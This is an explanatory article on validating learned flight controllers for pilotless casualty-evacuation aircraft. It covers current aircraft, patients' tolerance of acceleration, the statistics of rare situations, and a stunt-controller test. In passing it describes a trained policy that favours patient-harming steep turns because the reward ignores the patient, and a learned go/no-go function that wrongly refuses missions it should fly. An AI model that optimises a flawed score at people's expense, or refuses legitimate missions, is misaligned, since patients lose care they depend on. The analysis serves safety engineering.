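# Safety Validation of Learned Flight Control for Medical Evacuation Aircraft

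## Pilotless medical evacuation and the functions that can be learned

Medical evacuation is the movement of a patient by air to a place where they can receive care. Military usage distinguishes MEDEVAC, which uses a dedicated aircraft with medical care on board, from CASEVAC (casualty evacuation), which uses any available vehicle. Most of the pilotless aircraft that armed forces tried for this purpose in 2026 fall under CASEVAC. These aircraft carry a stretcher and perhaps oxygen, but often nobody who can treat the patient on the way. They spare crews from flying into areas that mines, artillery or hostile drones have closed to rescuers. In October 2026 the Ukrainian military reported that drones had lifted wounded soldiers out of such areas for the first time.

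Pilotless flight does not require machine learning. Autopilots have held height and heading for decades using equations that engineers wrote and can inspect. A *learned controller*, or *policy*, is a function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into flight commands or decisions. Its numerical settings come from training on data or simulated flights, so engineers have no written rules to check. Many functions in a medical evacuation could be learned, and how hard it is to show that the aircraft is safe depends a good deal on which ones are.

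### One flight, step by step

*Autonomous Cessna Caravan Air Ambulance To Be Tested By U.S. Military* (Trevithick, 2026) describes a mission planned by Merlin, an American developer of autonomous flight software. A Cessna Grand Caravan, a single-engined turboprop, will receive its orders, plan a route, fly to an austere collection site, wait while people load a simulated patient, and fly back.

The flight begins with tasking, in which someone on the ground reports a casualty, a position and whatever they know of the injuries and the threat, and a commander decides whether to send an aircraft. Conventional software can handle a form with fixed fields, but developers would now use a learned language model for a hurried radio message. Merlin plans to use natural language processing to let its system communicate with air traffic control. A trained model could also rank casualties by urgency or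 advise on whether to launch.

Planning turns the task into a route. The software usually does this with a search. It lays a graph over the map, weights each leg by distance, fuel and known threats, rules out legs that pass too close to terrain, and finds the path with the lowest total weight. A learned model may supply some of the weights, such as the chance of meeting a hostile drone over a given valley, while the search stays conventional. Alternatively, a learned policy may output the whole route. If a learned threat estimate is wrong, a conventional search may send the aircraft over a dangerous valley, but the route will still clear the hills on its map. A route output by a policy has no such assurance until another program has tested it.

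Low-level control begins at departure. It sends commands to the engine, rotors or control surfaces many times a second, and most of the software that does this is conventional. Inner loops correct the difference between the aircraft's desired and measured attitude, and outer loops do the same for speed, height and track. Engineers have a mature theory of how much disturbance these loops tolerate. A neural network can replace them, and this is most tempting when the aircraft is hard to model, for instance when a stretcher is swinging from a cable beneath it. Errors in low-level control can show within a second or two, which leaves little time for a monitor or a person to intervene.

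In cruise, the main tasks become perception and rerouting. Perception is the function most likely to be learned on any of these aircraft, because hand-written rules do badly at finding a wire or another aircraft in a camera image. On Airbus's MQ-72C cargo helicopter, a human operator supplies the flight plan and software from Shield AI interprets the sensor imagery, according to TechRadar's *'Autonomously commanded from up to 70 miles away'*. In one exercise, a no-fly zone appeared in the helicopter's path and the onboard system computed a way round it. A safety pilot was aboard but never had to take over. TechRadar does not report whether the new route came from a trained policy or from an ordinary search with one more boundary on the map, which an observer on the ground could not have determined by watching the flight.

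The next function is choosing a landing site, which is partly a matter of geometry. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, returns a cloud of points. Conventional software can fit a flat surface to these points and reject ground that is too steep or too rough, but this misses other hazards. The Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine's military debuts aerial rescue drones hoping to cut evacuation times* (2026) describes how StarGate, a six-rotor evacuation drone from the Ukrainian company SkyFall, landed to collect a wounded man in October 2026. The tall grass there was tangled with fibre-optic cable from other drones, and the soldiers feared that StarGate would get stuck. The field would have passed a slope check. Recognising cable in grass takes a trained classifier, which works only if its training images included something similar. Troops on the ground also guide helicopters in with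 coloured smoke, infrared strobes and hand signals, and software would have to learn to read these too.

Loading a patient changes the aircraft's weight and balance and brings people close to propellers or rotors, and something must determine when it is safe to leave. A load sensor and a button that a soldier presses can do this. Removing the button requires a vision system that can tell a secured patient from one with a loose strap.

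The same functions run on the return leg with a patient aboard, so a turn that was harmless on the way out may now harm the patient. Designers also have to decide in advance what the aircraft will do if the radio link fails. Merlin's aircraft should continue along its authorised plan. StarGate can plot its own route back to a safe zone, according to its maker in UA.News' *Ukraine has developed an aerial drone to evacuate the wounded*. The decision to turn back can be a one-line fixed rule. Finding the way home while an enemy jams satellite navigation is much harder. A common approach is to match camera images against a stored map, which often relies on trained networks.

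### Training, limits of use, and two kinds of checking

Engineers can fit a policy by imitation, recording expert pilots and adjusting the network until its commands match theirs. *Reinforcement learning* works by trial and error. The policy flies a mission, almost always in a simulator; a program awards points for what happened; and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. In its simplest form, training pushes up the quantity

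J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

where π is the policy, r_t the reward at time step t, T the last step of the mission, and E the average over the missions that the simulator generates. The probabilities with which it generates weather, faults, terrain and traffic make up the *scenario distribution*.

Suppose the designers award 100 points for reaching the hospital, subtract 1,000 for a crash and subtract 1 for every minute in the air. This score does not account for the patient's physical condition. A steep turn that saves half a minute raises the score, so training will favour it even if it harms a patient who has lost a litre of blood.

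An *operational design domain* is the declared set of conditions in which a system should work, such as wind below 25 knots, surveyed airstrips and one patient on a stretcher. It applies to every flight of that system, while the authorised plan for a single mission is narrower. Merlin's software has to keep its decisions within parameters that people set beforehand, according to Spider's Web's *Powietrzna karetka przyleci bez pilota. Właśnie ją testują* (2026). A *rare situation* is a condition or combination of conditions that is unlikely on any given mission, whether or not anyone thought to simulate it. Rare situations can occur well inside the declared domain. For example, a sensor fault during a crosswind landing with a shifting load may break none of the stated limits.

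*Verification* checks a system against its stated requirements, while *validation* checks that the system and its requirements suit the real task. If a requirement caps acceleration at 2 g, twice the normal pull of gravity, verification can establish that the controller never exceeds 2 g. Validation has to establish that 2 g is a sensible limit for a patient who is bleeding. A controller can meet all its stated requirements and still kill people, and civil and military authorities want evidence from both verification and validation.

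### The aircraft at the end of 2026

The US Army received its first H-60Mx in March 2026. The aircraft is a Black Hawk helicopter that Sikorsky rebuilt, with funding from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, to add electronic flight controls, a new flight computer, extra sensors and Sikorsky's own autonomy software, Matrix. According to FlightGlobal, an algorithm flies the aircraft using data from those sensors, and people with no pilot training have directed an earlier demonstrator from a touchscreen tablet. According to an Army release quoted by Military Times, the helicopter could fly without a crew aboard, either performing the mission on its own or supervised by a remote crew at a ground station. Possible uses include resupply and casualty evacuation under fire.

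These accounts do not state whether any part of Matrix is learned, and the answer could change. Alaska Native News' *Army Aviation Takes Major Leap With Delivery of First Autonomous-Ready Black Hawk* explains that the package includes a development kit that lets other companies add their own software and sensors. A supplier could use it to add a trained component. In April an Army general described the aircraft as a testbed for working out interfaces and sensor packages, according to Defense Daily's *Army's Work With H-60Mx Black Hawk To Inform Bringing Autonomy To MV-75*. It will be some time before there is evidence that the aircraft can carry casualties safely.

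Near Earth Autonomy, a Pittsburgh company, is converting older Black Hawks under the name RUC-60. In exercises at Tullahoma, Tennessee, on 19 November, the helicopter took off and landed by itself, followed terrain at 300 feet, avoided obstacles that its lidar detected, and assessed unprepared landing areas for slope and other hazards. An onboard system called Captain flies the aircraft, and people can change its orders. AVweb reports that operators on the ground sent holding commands to the helicopter from more than 45 nautical miles away. The Army is funding the conversion for cargo transport, and the published account describes no exercise with a real or simulated patient.

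An earlier FlightGlobal article describes the RUC-60's autopilot, a commercial four-axis unit, as enabling "deterministic control". That suggests conventional low-level control, but a neural network whose training has stopped can also be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. The public accounts do not say whether Captain's perception or route decisions are learned. In the same article, Near Earth's chief technology officer, Lyle Chamberlain, says that software that replaces the crew has to take over all of the crew's duties, including those that people take for granted, such as making sense of a chaotic scene together with the troops on the ground. This point applies more to evacuation than to cargo.

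Merlin's contract with US Africa Command is worth 500,000 dollars, which Trevithick calls very small. It pays for one demonstration in Morocco, which Spider's Web places in early December. Published accounts describe the plan but report no result yet. The mission is meant to run without a flight crew or remote ground station, so the onboard system, Merlin Pilot, has to handle planning, navigation and unexpected events. In AVweb's *Textron, Merlin Unveil Autonomous SkyCourier Concept*, Merlin's chief executive says the system has made hundreds of autonomous flights on Caravans and other types, but there is no breakdown of how many had a safety pilot or what went wrong on them. Trevithick calls the system an AI-driven copilot. Language processing of the kind Merlin describes nearly always involves trained models today, but the accounts do not say whether the part that flies the aeroplane uses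 them.

Drones have already carried patients in Ukraine. On 19 October 2026 the military announced that a heavy hexacopter, Gurzuf Defence's Ayudag-6, had lifted a badly wounded infantryman from a position that ground robots could not reach. One drone delivered a harness, then a second arrived with a winch, and the soldier clipped himself in while comrades talked him through it. Engineers had modified the aircraft so that it would not overturn or let the patient swing too far. The manufacturer says the mission covered 62 kilometres in just under 75 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *Ukraine Makes Battlefield History With World's First Drone Airlift of Wounded Soldier* (2026), which adds that the military has not disclosed the exact date or place. Censor.NET's *Defence Forces carried out world's first aerial evacuation from front line* says the operator belonged to the 30th Mechanised Brigade,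 while New Atlas' *Ukrainian hexacopter drone executes world-first aerial medevac* credits the 92nd Assault Brigade. A human flew the aircraft, and none of these accounts mentions a learned controller.

StarGate is harder to classify. In LB.ua's *Міноборони* (2026), the Ukrainian defence ministry credits artificial intelligence with the navigation on the drone's first two evacuations. Yet The Straits Times' *In the 'kill zone', Ukraine bets on flying evacuation drones*, which includes an interview with the pilot of one of those missions, reports that Russian jamming briefly cut his link and left the drone hovering. Most likely, a person steers and software works out the drone's position when satellite signals fail. If a trained network does that work, a learned function has already helped to carry wounded people, but SkyFall has not said what its "AI" consists of. In mid-October, shortly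 before the first missions, Africanews' *Ukraine unveils flying ambulance drone that could save lives in minutes* (2026) noted that the company had published no trial findings. An officer in the unit that uses the drone wanted at least a month of operation before judging it.

There is no public information on whether the low-level controller is learned in any of the five aircraft. In a press release, "AI" can mean a neural network or a type of route search that engineers have used for half a century. Evidence of how learned flight control behaves under stress therefore has to come mainly from other aircraft and from cars.

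### What counts as failure

Aviation has most experience in counting crashes, but an evacuation can also fail with the aircraft intact. Lonnie Petersen, who runs an aerospace physiology laboratory at MIT, complains that planners treat patients as "cargo". Her conference slides, Petersen (2026), *SAFEVAC*, set out a programme to measure what flight does to people who are losing blood. They also point to a NATO document on "Safe Ride" standards for automated casualty evacuation, which outlines requirements and gaps. Patients tolerate acceleration and vibration less well than healthy people do, but by Petersen's account there were no data to quantify the difference, which must be known to set a safety limit.

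Her group first looked for one in a centrifuge. Volunteers lay with their lower bodies under reduced pressure, which draws blood towards the legs, to imitate losing 10, 15 and 25 per cent of their blood. The researchers applied the same acceleration profile at each level and measured how far tolerance fell. The group then ran flight tests with the US Air Force and its Test Pilot School, covering nine sorties and 28 flight hours and including evasive manoeuvres. Petersen reports that blood loss and acceleration together do more harm than their separate effects would suggest. Unlike the volunteers, real casualties also suffer pain, cold and torn tissue, and their limits may be lower.

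Limiting acceleration to protect the patient can conflict with flight safety, particularly in turns. In a level turn at bank angle φ, the load on everyone aboard is 1/cos φ times normal gravity. At 30 degrees that is 1.15 g, which a passenger barely notices. At 60 degrees it is 2 g, the top of the range in Petersen's in-flight measurements. But the radius of the turn is v²/(g tan φ), where v is the speed and g the acceleration of gravity, so at the same speed the 30-degree turn needs three times the radius of the 60-degree turn. In a narrow valley, or with a hostile drone closing in, the aircraft may need to turn steeply enough to drain blood from the patient's brain. A single fixed limit on the controller's acceleration will therefore be too strict in some cases or too loose in others.

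Blood pressure is a poor guide to where the limit lies. The body compensates for bleeding by narrowing vessels and raising the heart rate, and pressure holds up fairly well until compensation runs out, at a loss of roughly 30 to 40 per cent. Software that watched blood pressure would get its warning late. Petersen's group instead estimates how much capacity to compensate remains. The usual form of such a measure is

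reserve(t) = 1 − BLV(t) / BLV_HDD

where BLV(t) is the volume of blood that the patient has lost by time t and BLV_HDD is the loss at which their circulation would collapse. Someone who would collapse after losing 2 litres and has lost 1.2 has a reserve of 0.4. Nobody can measure either volume directly in a wounded soldier, so an algorithm infers the reserve from the shape of the pulse waveform, and the group's version adjusts it for acceleration. On their scale 0.7 calls for attention and 0.4 is critical.

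The group used this relation to draw up a planning chart. For a given reserve, it shows how much acceleration a patient can take, sustained or in a brief bank, before the chance of dropping below 0.4 passes a chosen level, marked on the chart at 20 per cent. An autonomous aircraft could use the same relation in flight, loosening its acceleration limits for a stable patient and tightening them for one who is deteriorating. The group has also compared human pilots with automatic flight in a second campaign of 18 sorties, on a course with no-fly zones and progressive simulated blood loss. Its results on automatic trajectory planning are preliminary and unpublished.

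Adjusting the flight to the patient's condition also adds a component that can fail. The group presents its waveform algorithm as interpretable AI, fitted to centrifuge and flight data. If a sensor slips on a cold, wet finger and the estimate is 0.8 when the true value is 0.4, the aircraft will turn too hard even if every other system is working, and most of these flights carry no medic who could notice. Tests with dummies cannot settle such questions, because a dummy with instruments can record the accelerations but has no circulation that could collapse. Task & Purpose's *The Army is testing medevac drones that lift injured soldiers from battlefields* (2026) describes one such test, in which US soldiers loaded a dummy onto a large Flowcopter drone in Poland in May 2026.

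Delay also harms patients, but unlike a crash, it leaves no wreckage to investigate. One of the first soldiers StarGate carried had waited two days with half his foot gone, and his flight took less than 15 minutes. Ground robots in that unit's sector need two to three hours just to reach a position, according to the Associated Press' *AP gets exclusive look at 'StarGate,' Ukraine's first aerial drone*. A controller that takes a wide detour around every doubtful radar return, or circles a landing site until the ground is confirmed safe, may never damage an aircraft but still lose patients whom a less cautious one would have delivered alive.

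The extreme case is a mission that the system wrongly refuses. StarGate's crew broke off two attempts before succeeding, the first because they had spotted several Russian attack drones. Those were human judgements, and probably sound ones. A learned go/no-go function would make the same kind of judgement from its training, and a heavy penalty for crashes can teach it to refuse missions it should fly. In an invented example, a casualty has a 40 per cent chance of dying if nobody comes, and the flight has a 5 per cent chance of crashing but otherwise cuts the risk of death to 10 per cent. If a crash is always fatal, launching carries a 14.5 per cent risk of death (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10), compared with 40 per cent for refusing. Launching is much the better choice here, even though a 5 per cent crash rate would ground any airliner.

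The calculation depends on what other means of evacuation are available. Gurzuf Defence's co-founder calls aerial rescue by drone a last resort, for when there is no other way out. The same 5 per cent would be indefensible if a ground vehicle could safely fetch the patient within the hour. Test missions for a learned controller therefore need to include cases where the controller should fly into danger, and to record each refusal along with what would have happened to the patient.

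## Why simulated training missions miss rare situations

Whether training includes a particular emergency depends on how likely the simulator is to generate it in each mission and on how many missions the developers run.

Suppose the emergency has probability p on each mission, and that missions are independent. A single mission lacks it with probability 1 − p, so

P(absent from all N missions) = (1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

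where the approximation holds for small p. With p at one in a million and N at a million, this comes to about 0.37. It is natural to expect a one-in-a-million event to turn up somewhere in a million tries, but more than a third of the time it does not. Three million missions bring the figure down to 5 per cent.

### Counting the emergencies that training never met

Now imagine a simulator that can generate 1,000 kinds of emergency, each with a probability of one in a million. About one mission in a thousand then contains an emergency of some kind. A million missions leave roughly 368 of the kinds, or 37 per cent, unmet. Each of those has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on the next mission, so about 3.7 missions in 10,000 will confront the policy with a kind of emergency on which it never trained. The general formula, which Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly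 on Information About the Seen*, derive for any set of categories, adds up all the kinds:

M = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^N

Here pᵢ is the probability of kind i, and M, the *missing mass*, is the expected chance that the next mission brings something new.

To calculate M this way, developers would need a complete list of emergencies with their probabilities, and they rarely have one. The *Good-Turing estimate*, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, needs only the log of missions already flown:

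M ≈ f₁/N

where f₁ is the number of kinds that appear in the log exactly once. To see why this works, take one mission out of the log and ask whether it would have surprised someone who had seen only the rest. It would have done so exactly when its kind of emergency appears nowhere else, which makes it one of the f₁. The share of missions that would have been surprises is therefore f₁/N. In the example, each kind has a chance of Np(1 − p)^(N−1), again about 0.37, of appearing exactly once. The log should contain about 368 such kinds, and 368 divided by a million gives back the 3.7 in 10,000.

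According to results collected by Lee and Böhme, the Good-Turing estimate's average error is at most about 2/N, which is negligible here. Chance adds a larger error, typically about 7 per cent in the example. Better estimators exist, such as Lee and Böhme's, which uses an evolutionary search to tailor the estimator to each sample and has about 80 per cent of Good-Turing's mean squared error. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) points out that Good-Turing helps mostly with rare items and in practice needs a cut-off above which analysts return to plain frequencies. These differences matter little to a safety engineer who wants to know whether the missing mass is one in a thousand or one in a million.

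The estimate is more useful for judging what share of future emergencies the policy has been trained to handle, which a count of emergencies cannot show. A second simulator might generate a million kinds of emergency, each with a probability of one in a billion. As with the simulator above, one mission in a thousand would contain an emergency, so a million missions would produce about 1,000 of them. If engineers retrained the policy on every kind they met, and the retraining always worked, they would have dealt with 63 per cent of future emergencies in the first simulator but only a tenth of one per cent in the second, where almost every future emergency would again be new. Engineers can use the logs to tell which situation they are in, because 368 of the 632 kinds seen in the first simulator appear only once, compared with nearly all of the 1,000 in the second.

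Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, thinks the hazards on public roads have a *heavy tail*, meaning that a huge number of individually unlikely events add up to a considerable risk. In his 2018 abstract *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he warned that such a tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving until something fails and then fixing it. No one has published the logs that would show how heavy the tail is for casualty evacuation under fire, though an enemy who keeps inventing new hazards is unlikely to make it lighter.

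### Combinations of ordinary conditions

If each of the 1,000 kinds of emergency has a probability of one in a million per mission, more computing largely solves the problem. About ten million simulated missions would give a 95 per cent chance of meeting every kind at least once, and a computer cluster can fly that many. More computing is not enough to cover combinations of conditions, which become much rarer with each condition added. Three independent conditions that each occur on one mission in a hundred coincide on one in a million, and adding a fourth makes it one in a hundred million.

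*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) expresses the number of possible operating states as the product of the number of values each condition can take. Ten conditions, such as wind, visibility, load and battery temperature, with five equally likely levels each, give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Each additional condition with five levels multiplies that total by five. A million random missions would include each level of the ten conditions about 200,000 times, so a report that listed conditions one by one would show excellent coverage. Yet about 90 per cent of the combinations would never have occurred.

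That calculation overstates the problem. A neural network does not need to train on every combination, because it can interpolate between those it has trained on, and the same million missions contain any chosen combination of six levels about 64 times. Missing combinations cause harm when many conditions interact, or when the levels that interact are themselves rare.

Pal and colleagues try to measure how much of a system's operating range has too little data. Their *blind-spot mass* is the total probability of all states with fewer than some threshold number of training examples; with a threshold of one, it is the missing mass. They tested it on data from wearable motion sensors. Describing each moment by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding sensor tilt and movement intensity gave 78 states and a larger blind-spot mass. When they divided the states more finely still, about 95 per cent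 of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. They got the same figure from 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code.

The 95 per cent figure is little evidence about aircraft. Even for wristbands and hospitals, it is less informative than their agreement suggests, because most categories will hold fewer than five examples in any small dataset that is divided finely enough. The measure is more useful for comparing two training sets under one fixed list of conditions, or for finding which conditions have the least data. Pal and colleagues also define a version that weights each state by the harm a failure there would do. This version suits evacuation better, since a fault with a patient aboard matters more than the same fault on the way to collect one.

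An unfamiliar combination of familiar things is most dangerous when it calls for a different action from the one those things usually call for. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross and go on, but if the person is a road worker holding up the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. Training data will contain many people, poles and stop signs, but that does not teach the difference. The same problem can arise at landing sites, where coloured smoke can mark the place to land and a soldier waving both arms can be guiding the aircraft in. If the smoke is coming from a burning vehicle and the soldier is warning the aircraft off, a policy that has learned each signal separately may still land.

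### Events that nobody modelled

Some events have probability zero in the simulator because nobody included them. The chance of missing such an event in N simulated missions is (1 − 0)^N = 1, however large N is. The fibre-optic cable that worried the soldiers around StarGate is an example. A landing simulator built before drones began to trail such cable would have contained grass, slopes and rocks but no cable, so even a billion landings in it would not have produced a rotor snagged on cable. An event can also be missing because the simulated physics cannot produce it, for example when the air model omits an effect that matters near the ground.

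The Good-Turing estimate, when applied to simulated missions, does not account for situations that the simulator cannot produce. As the missions accumulate, every kind of emergency in the simulator eventually appears at least twice. The number of kinds seen exactly once, f₁, then falls to zero, and so does the estimated missing mass, but the chance that a real flight will meet a situation outside the simulator has not changed.

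When the estimate is applied to a log of real missions, it does cover events that the simulator leaves out, because any of them can happen on a real mission. But the log must contain many missions, flown under conditions like those of future missions. Pilotless casualty evacuation meets neither requirement, because only a handful of flights are known and the hazards at the front line change within months.

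Training data can also omit common conditions. Koopman describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. Raincoats and safety vests are common, but they can still be rare in a training set. Koopman therefore defines an edge case as anything the training data under-represents, however often it occurs in life. By this definition, snow is an edge case for an evacuation policy trained only on summer terrain.

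### Why one encounter teaches so little

An emergency that appears in training may still barely affect the policy. Under the scoring from the earlier example (100 points for reaching the hospital, minus 1,000 for a crash, minus 1 per minute), surviving an emergency instead of crashing raises a mission's score by 1,100 points. If the emergency has a probability of one in a million, surviving it adds only 0.0011 points to the average score, which is what training optimizes. Flying every mission one second faster adds 0.017 points, about fifteen times as much. Learning to survive all 1,000 kinds of emergency adds 1.1 points, the same as saving 66 seconds per flight. Training on this score will therefore mostly optimize for speed.

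Noise also makes rare emergencies hard to learn. Training proceeds in small steps. At each step, the algorithm flies a batch of missions and estimates the *gradient*, the direction in which to change the network's settings to raise the average score. A batch of 10,000 missions has about a 1 per cent chance of including a given one-in-a-million emergency. About 99 per cent of steps therefore provide no information about that emergency, and the changes they make for other reasons can undo whatever the policy had learned about it.

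Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put this into mathematics. They divide the training data into safety-critical events, which make up a fraction ρ of it, and ordinary events, and assume that the ordinary ones contribute nothing to the gradient on average. The algorithm could then estimate the gradient from the critical events alone and get the same answer in expectation. The ordinary events add only scatter. Under the further assumption that the size of an individual contribution does not depend on which group it comes from,

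variance using all data ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using critical events only

With ρ at one in a million, the ordinary data make the variance of the estimate at least a million times larger. In the 2024 *Nature Communications* version of *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng say that the variance grows exponentially with rarity, which they define as the number of zeros in ρ. This is the same relation, since each added zero makes the events ten times rarer and the variance ten times larger.

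The theorem fits the task Liu and Feng had in mind better than it fits training an evacuation policy. They wanted to train simulated drivers to provoke accidents in order to test a car, and quiet traffic contains nothing useful for that. An evacuation policy also has to learn how to take off, cruise and land, so its ordinary missions do contribute to the gradient. They pull the policy towards routine performance as well as adding noise, and a developer cannot simply discard them.

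Two of Liu and Feng's other points apply more directly to aircraft. First, crashes alone make poor training data, because the algorithm also needs near-misses, in which the policy recovered, to work out which actions made the difference. Second, improvement gets harder as the policy gets better, because it fails less often and so produces fewer examples to learn from. They say that existing methods for unbalanced data in perception can handle one class outnumbering another by up to about a thousand to one, but safety-critical cases in driving are often rarer than one in a million. They mention aerospace as a field with the same difficulty but offer no data from it.

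Experiments had already shown that a controller trained in simulation can still fail in rare situations. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid figure with 21 joint movements to stand without falling. After nearly 300,000 training episodes, the typical version fell about once in 110,000 attempts. Random testing needed more than 300,000 further episodes to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a single fall, so a tester who ran as many episodes as the training had used could have seen none. The researchers also compared 50 versions saved at different stages of training. Random testing produced no falls in 36 of them, so it could not show which of those 36 were safer. They then restarted the figure from every position in which it had fallen during training. One version had learned to cope with all of those positions but still fell from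 others.

These were small networks on toy tasks, so their failure rates can't be used to estimate those of a controller trained in 2026, but the arithmetic of detecting a rare failure is the same for both. Later researchers have mostly tried to change the data. In 2023 a team that included Liu and Feng published dense reinforcement learning, a method for training the virtual cars that surround a vehicle under test. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, the method removes information irrelevant to safety before the training. The University of Michigan (2023) reported that tests with these cars ran thousands of times faster, though this did not make the vehicle under test any safer.

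### Oversampling and its costs

Developers can make rare emergencies more common in the simulator. In the example with 1,000 kinds of emergency, they could set the simulator so that one mission in ten contains an emergency, which raises the frequency of each kind from one in a million missions to one in ten thousand. A million missions would then include each kind about 100 times, and the chance of missing any of them would be practically zero.

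The policy now trains in a world far more dangerous than the real one. To correct for this, the algorithm multiplies each mission's contribution by a weight

w = (probability in the real distribution)/(probability in the training distribution)

Each emergency gets a weight of 0.01 and each ordinary mission about 1.11. The weighted average equals the average under the original distribution, and the variance of the emergencies' contribution falls by a factor of about 100. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*.

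But the weights restore the original priorities. Surviving a given emergency is again worth 0.0011 points, and a second saved on every flight is worth fifteen times as much. Developers who want emergencies to have more influence on the policy have to raise the crash penalty or leave the weights out, and either change makes the policy more cautious everywhere. Too much caution leads to the wrongly refused missions described earlier, so how much to allow is a medical and military judgement that should not be left to the training software's defaults.

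Calculating the weights also requires the real probability of each condition. Engineers can take the rate of a sensor fault from maintenance records, but nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of meeting a hostile drone over a given valley next month. An estimate that is ten times too low makes the weight ten times too low.

The weights become unstable when there are many conditions. Suppose each of several independent conditions is bad on 10 per cent of real missions, and the developers raise this to 50 per cent in training. The weight is then 0.2 for a bad value and 1.8 for a good one, and a mission's total weight is the product over all the conditions. With ten conditions, a few missions have very large weights and most have tiny ones, so a million weighted missions estimate the overall average only about as precisely as 7,000 ordinary ones. With twenty conditions, the equivalent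 is about 50 ordinary missions. Liu and Feng's preprint describes the same problem for cars, where the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables. For that reason, most tests of this type cover only short stretches of driving with few other moving objects.

Oversampling cannot produce an event that has zero probability in the simulator, so someone has to think of the event first. Developers of driving software now use language models to suggest scenes, and retrain the driving policy on the result. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPHINX* that such retraining can improve a policy on a narrow set of generated cases without correcting the weakness behind them. Two collisions get the same bad score even if the policy detected the other car too late in one and attended to the wrong part of the road in the other. Their system first examines what the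 policy attended to and how uncertain it was, then generates scenes aimed at the weakness it finds. They report more robust driving than earlier scene generators achieved, though only for cars in simulation.

Koopman is more doubtful that retraining can fix a fault. He cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo, the robotaxi company, train its cars to stop for school buses. He tentatively suggests that when a single network handles everything from camera image to steering, it is hard to work out which new data would correct one unwanted behavior. If he is right, designers of evacuation aircraft have a reason to keep perception, routing and control in separate components, even if that somewhat reduces performance.

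### A stunt controller outside its training conditions

Tests on a car show how far performance can fall when researchers change conditions that training had held fixed. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested G-Maneuver, a learned controller for the J-turn. In this stunt, a car drives backwards, spins through 180 degrees and continues in the same direction, facing forwards. Researchers study it as a last resort for avoiding a collision that braking can no longer prevent. Arab also co-wrote the earlier paper that reported a success rate of 90.11 per cent, so the new result counts against Arab's own earlier work.

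G-Maneuver sets a schedule of five phases rather than calculating a new command at every instant. Each phase has fixed commands for steering, throttle, brake and gear, and conditions for switching to the next phase. The most important conditions are the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer and the angle at which it stops rotating and counter-steers. The developers had tuned the schedule over 100 attempts on dry asphalt, always from the same starting state. The training score penalised error in the final heading, collisions and jerky movement.

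For the validation, the researchers varied six things in CARLA, a driving simulator:

| Condition | Values tested |
|---|---|
| Weather | clear, cloudy, fog, rain (tyre friction from 0.9 down to 0.6) |
| Wait between placing the car and starting | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 seconds |
| Reverse speed at which steering starts | 6, 10, 14, 18 metres per second |
| Angle at which counter-steering starts | 75, 90, 105 degrees |
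| Time of day | day, night |
| Time the run continues after the manoeuvre | 0, 5, 10 seconds |

That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,152 combinations, and they ran each one once. To pass, the car had to turn 180 degrees, give or take 10, while the controller was active. It also had to be settled when the controller handed back control, which the training score had not required. For the last half-second before that, the car could rotate at no more than 20 degrees per second, and its direction of travel could differ from its heading by no more than 15 degrees.

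The car completed the turn in 215 trials (18.7 per cent). Of these, 20 failed because the car was still spinning or sliding at hand-over, which left 195 accepted trials (16.9 per cent). The car turned too little in 666 trials, including 299 in which it barely turned, and too far in 271.

The two switching thresholds, speed and angle, interacted. At 10 metres per second, the controller passed between 37.5 and 56.2 per cent of its trials, depending on the angle, while at 6 metres per second it passed only with the smallest angle. Six of the twelve threshold pairs had no accepted trials, and a tester who varied one threshold at a time could have missed the pattern. The wait before starting had the largest effect of the physical conditions. No trial with a half-second wait passed in any weather, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension, which a tester would be unlikely to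 list as a hazard. Rain did not lower acceptance overall. Acceptance fell to 4.9 per cent in fog, but the car was already rolling slowly when those trials started, so either could be the cause.

The choice of pass mark also affected which setting came out best. The researchers' test harness had a built-in score that allowed an error of 25 degrees and kept measuring after the controller had handed over. The best setting by that score was 18 metres per second with a 105-degree threshold. Under the stricter test, that setting never completed the turn, because the car stopped short and coasted round afterwards.

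The fall from 90 to 17 per cent overstates the effect of new surroundings. The switching thresholds are part of the controller's own schedule, so most of the trials tested a deliberately altered schedule. At the best pair of thresholds, 54 of 96 trials passed. Excluding the trials with half-second waits, 54 of 72 passed, or 75 per cent, which is still a clear drop but a far smaller one. The 16.9 per cent figure also does not estimate performance on real roads, because the grid gives every combination equal weight however often it occurs. Time of day and follow-on time made no difference, as the researchers had expected, so the 1,152 trials cover 192 physically different cases, each run about six times.

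Only two of the trials used a real car. Both took place at about 6 metres per second in an open car park, where the simulation predicted that the turn would succeed. Both turns did succeed, at 179.3 and 170.7 degrees. Nobody has checked the predicted failures on hardware. Comparing the real and simulated turns also exposed errors in CARLA's simulated forces.

The study is indirect evidence about aircraft. A low-level flight controller corrects its commands many times a second and can recover from a poor start, which a schedule of fixed commands mostly cannot do. Developers of flight controllers also usually vary wind and load during training, whereas G-Maneuver trained on one surface from one starting state. The study's percentages therefore do not carry over to aircraft, but developers can still use its method of changing what training kept constant and judging the outcome by a standard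 that the reward did not contain. For an evacuation aircraft, that standard could be the acceleration a bleeding patient can survive, and the conditions to vary could include wind, ice, a shifting load and a swinging stretcher. Adding those four conditions at four levels each to a grid of this size would bring it to 294,912 trials.

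## How the simulator differs from the aircraft

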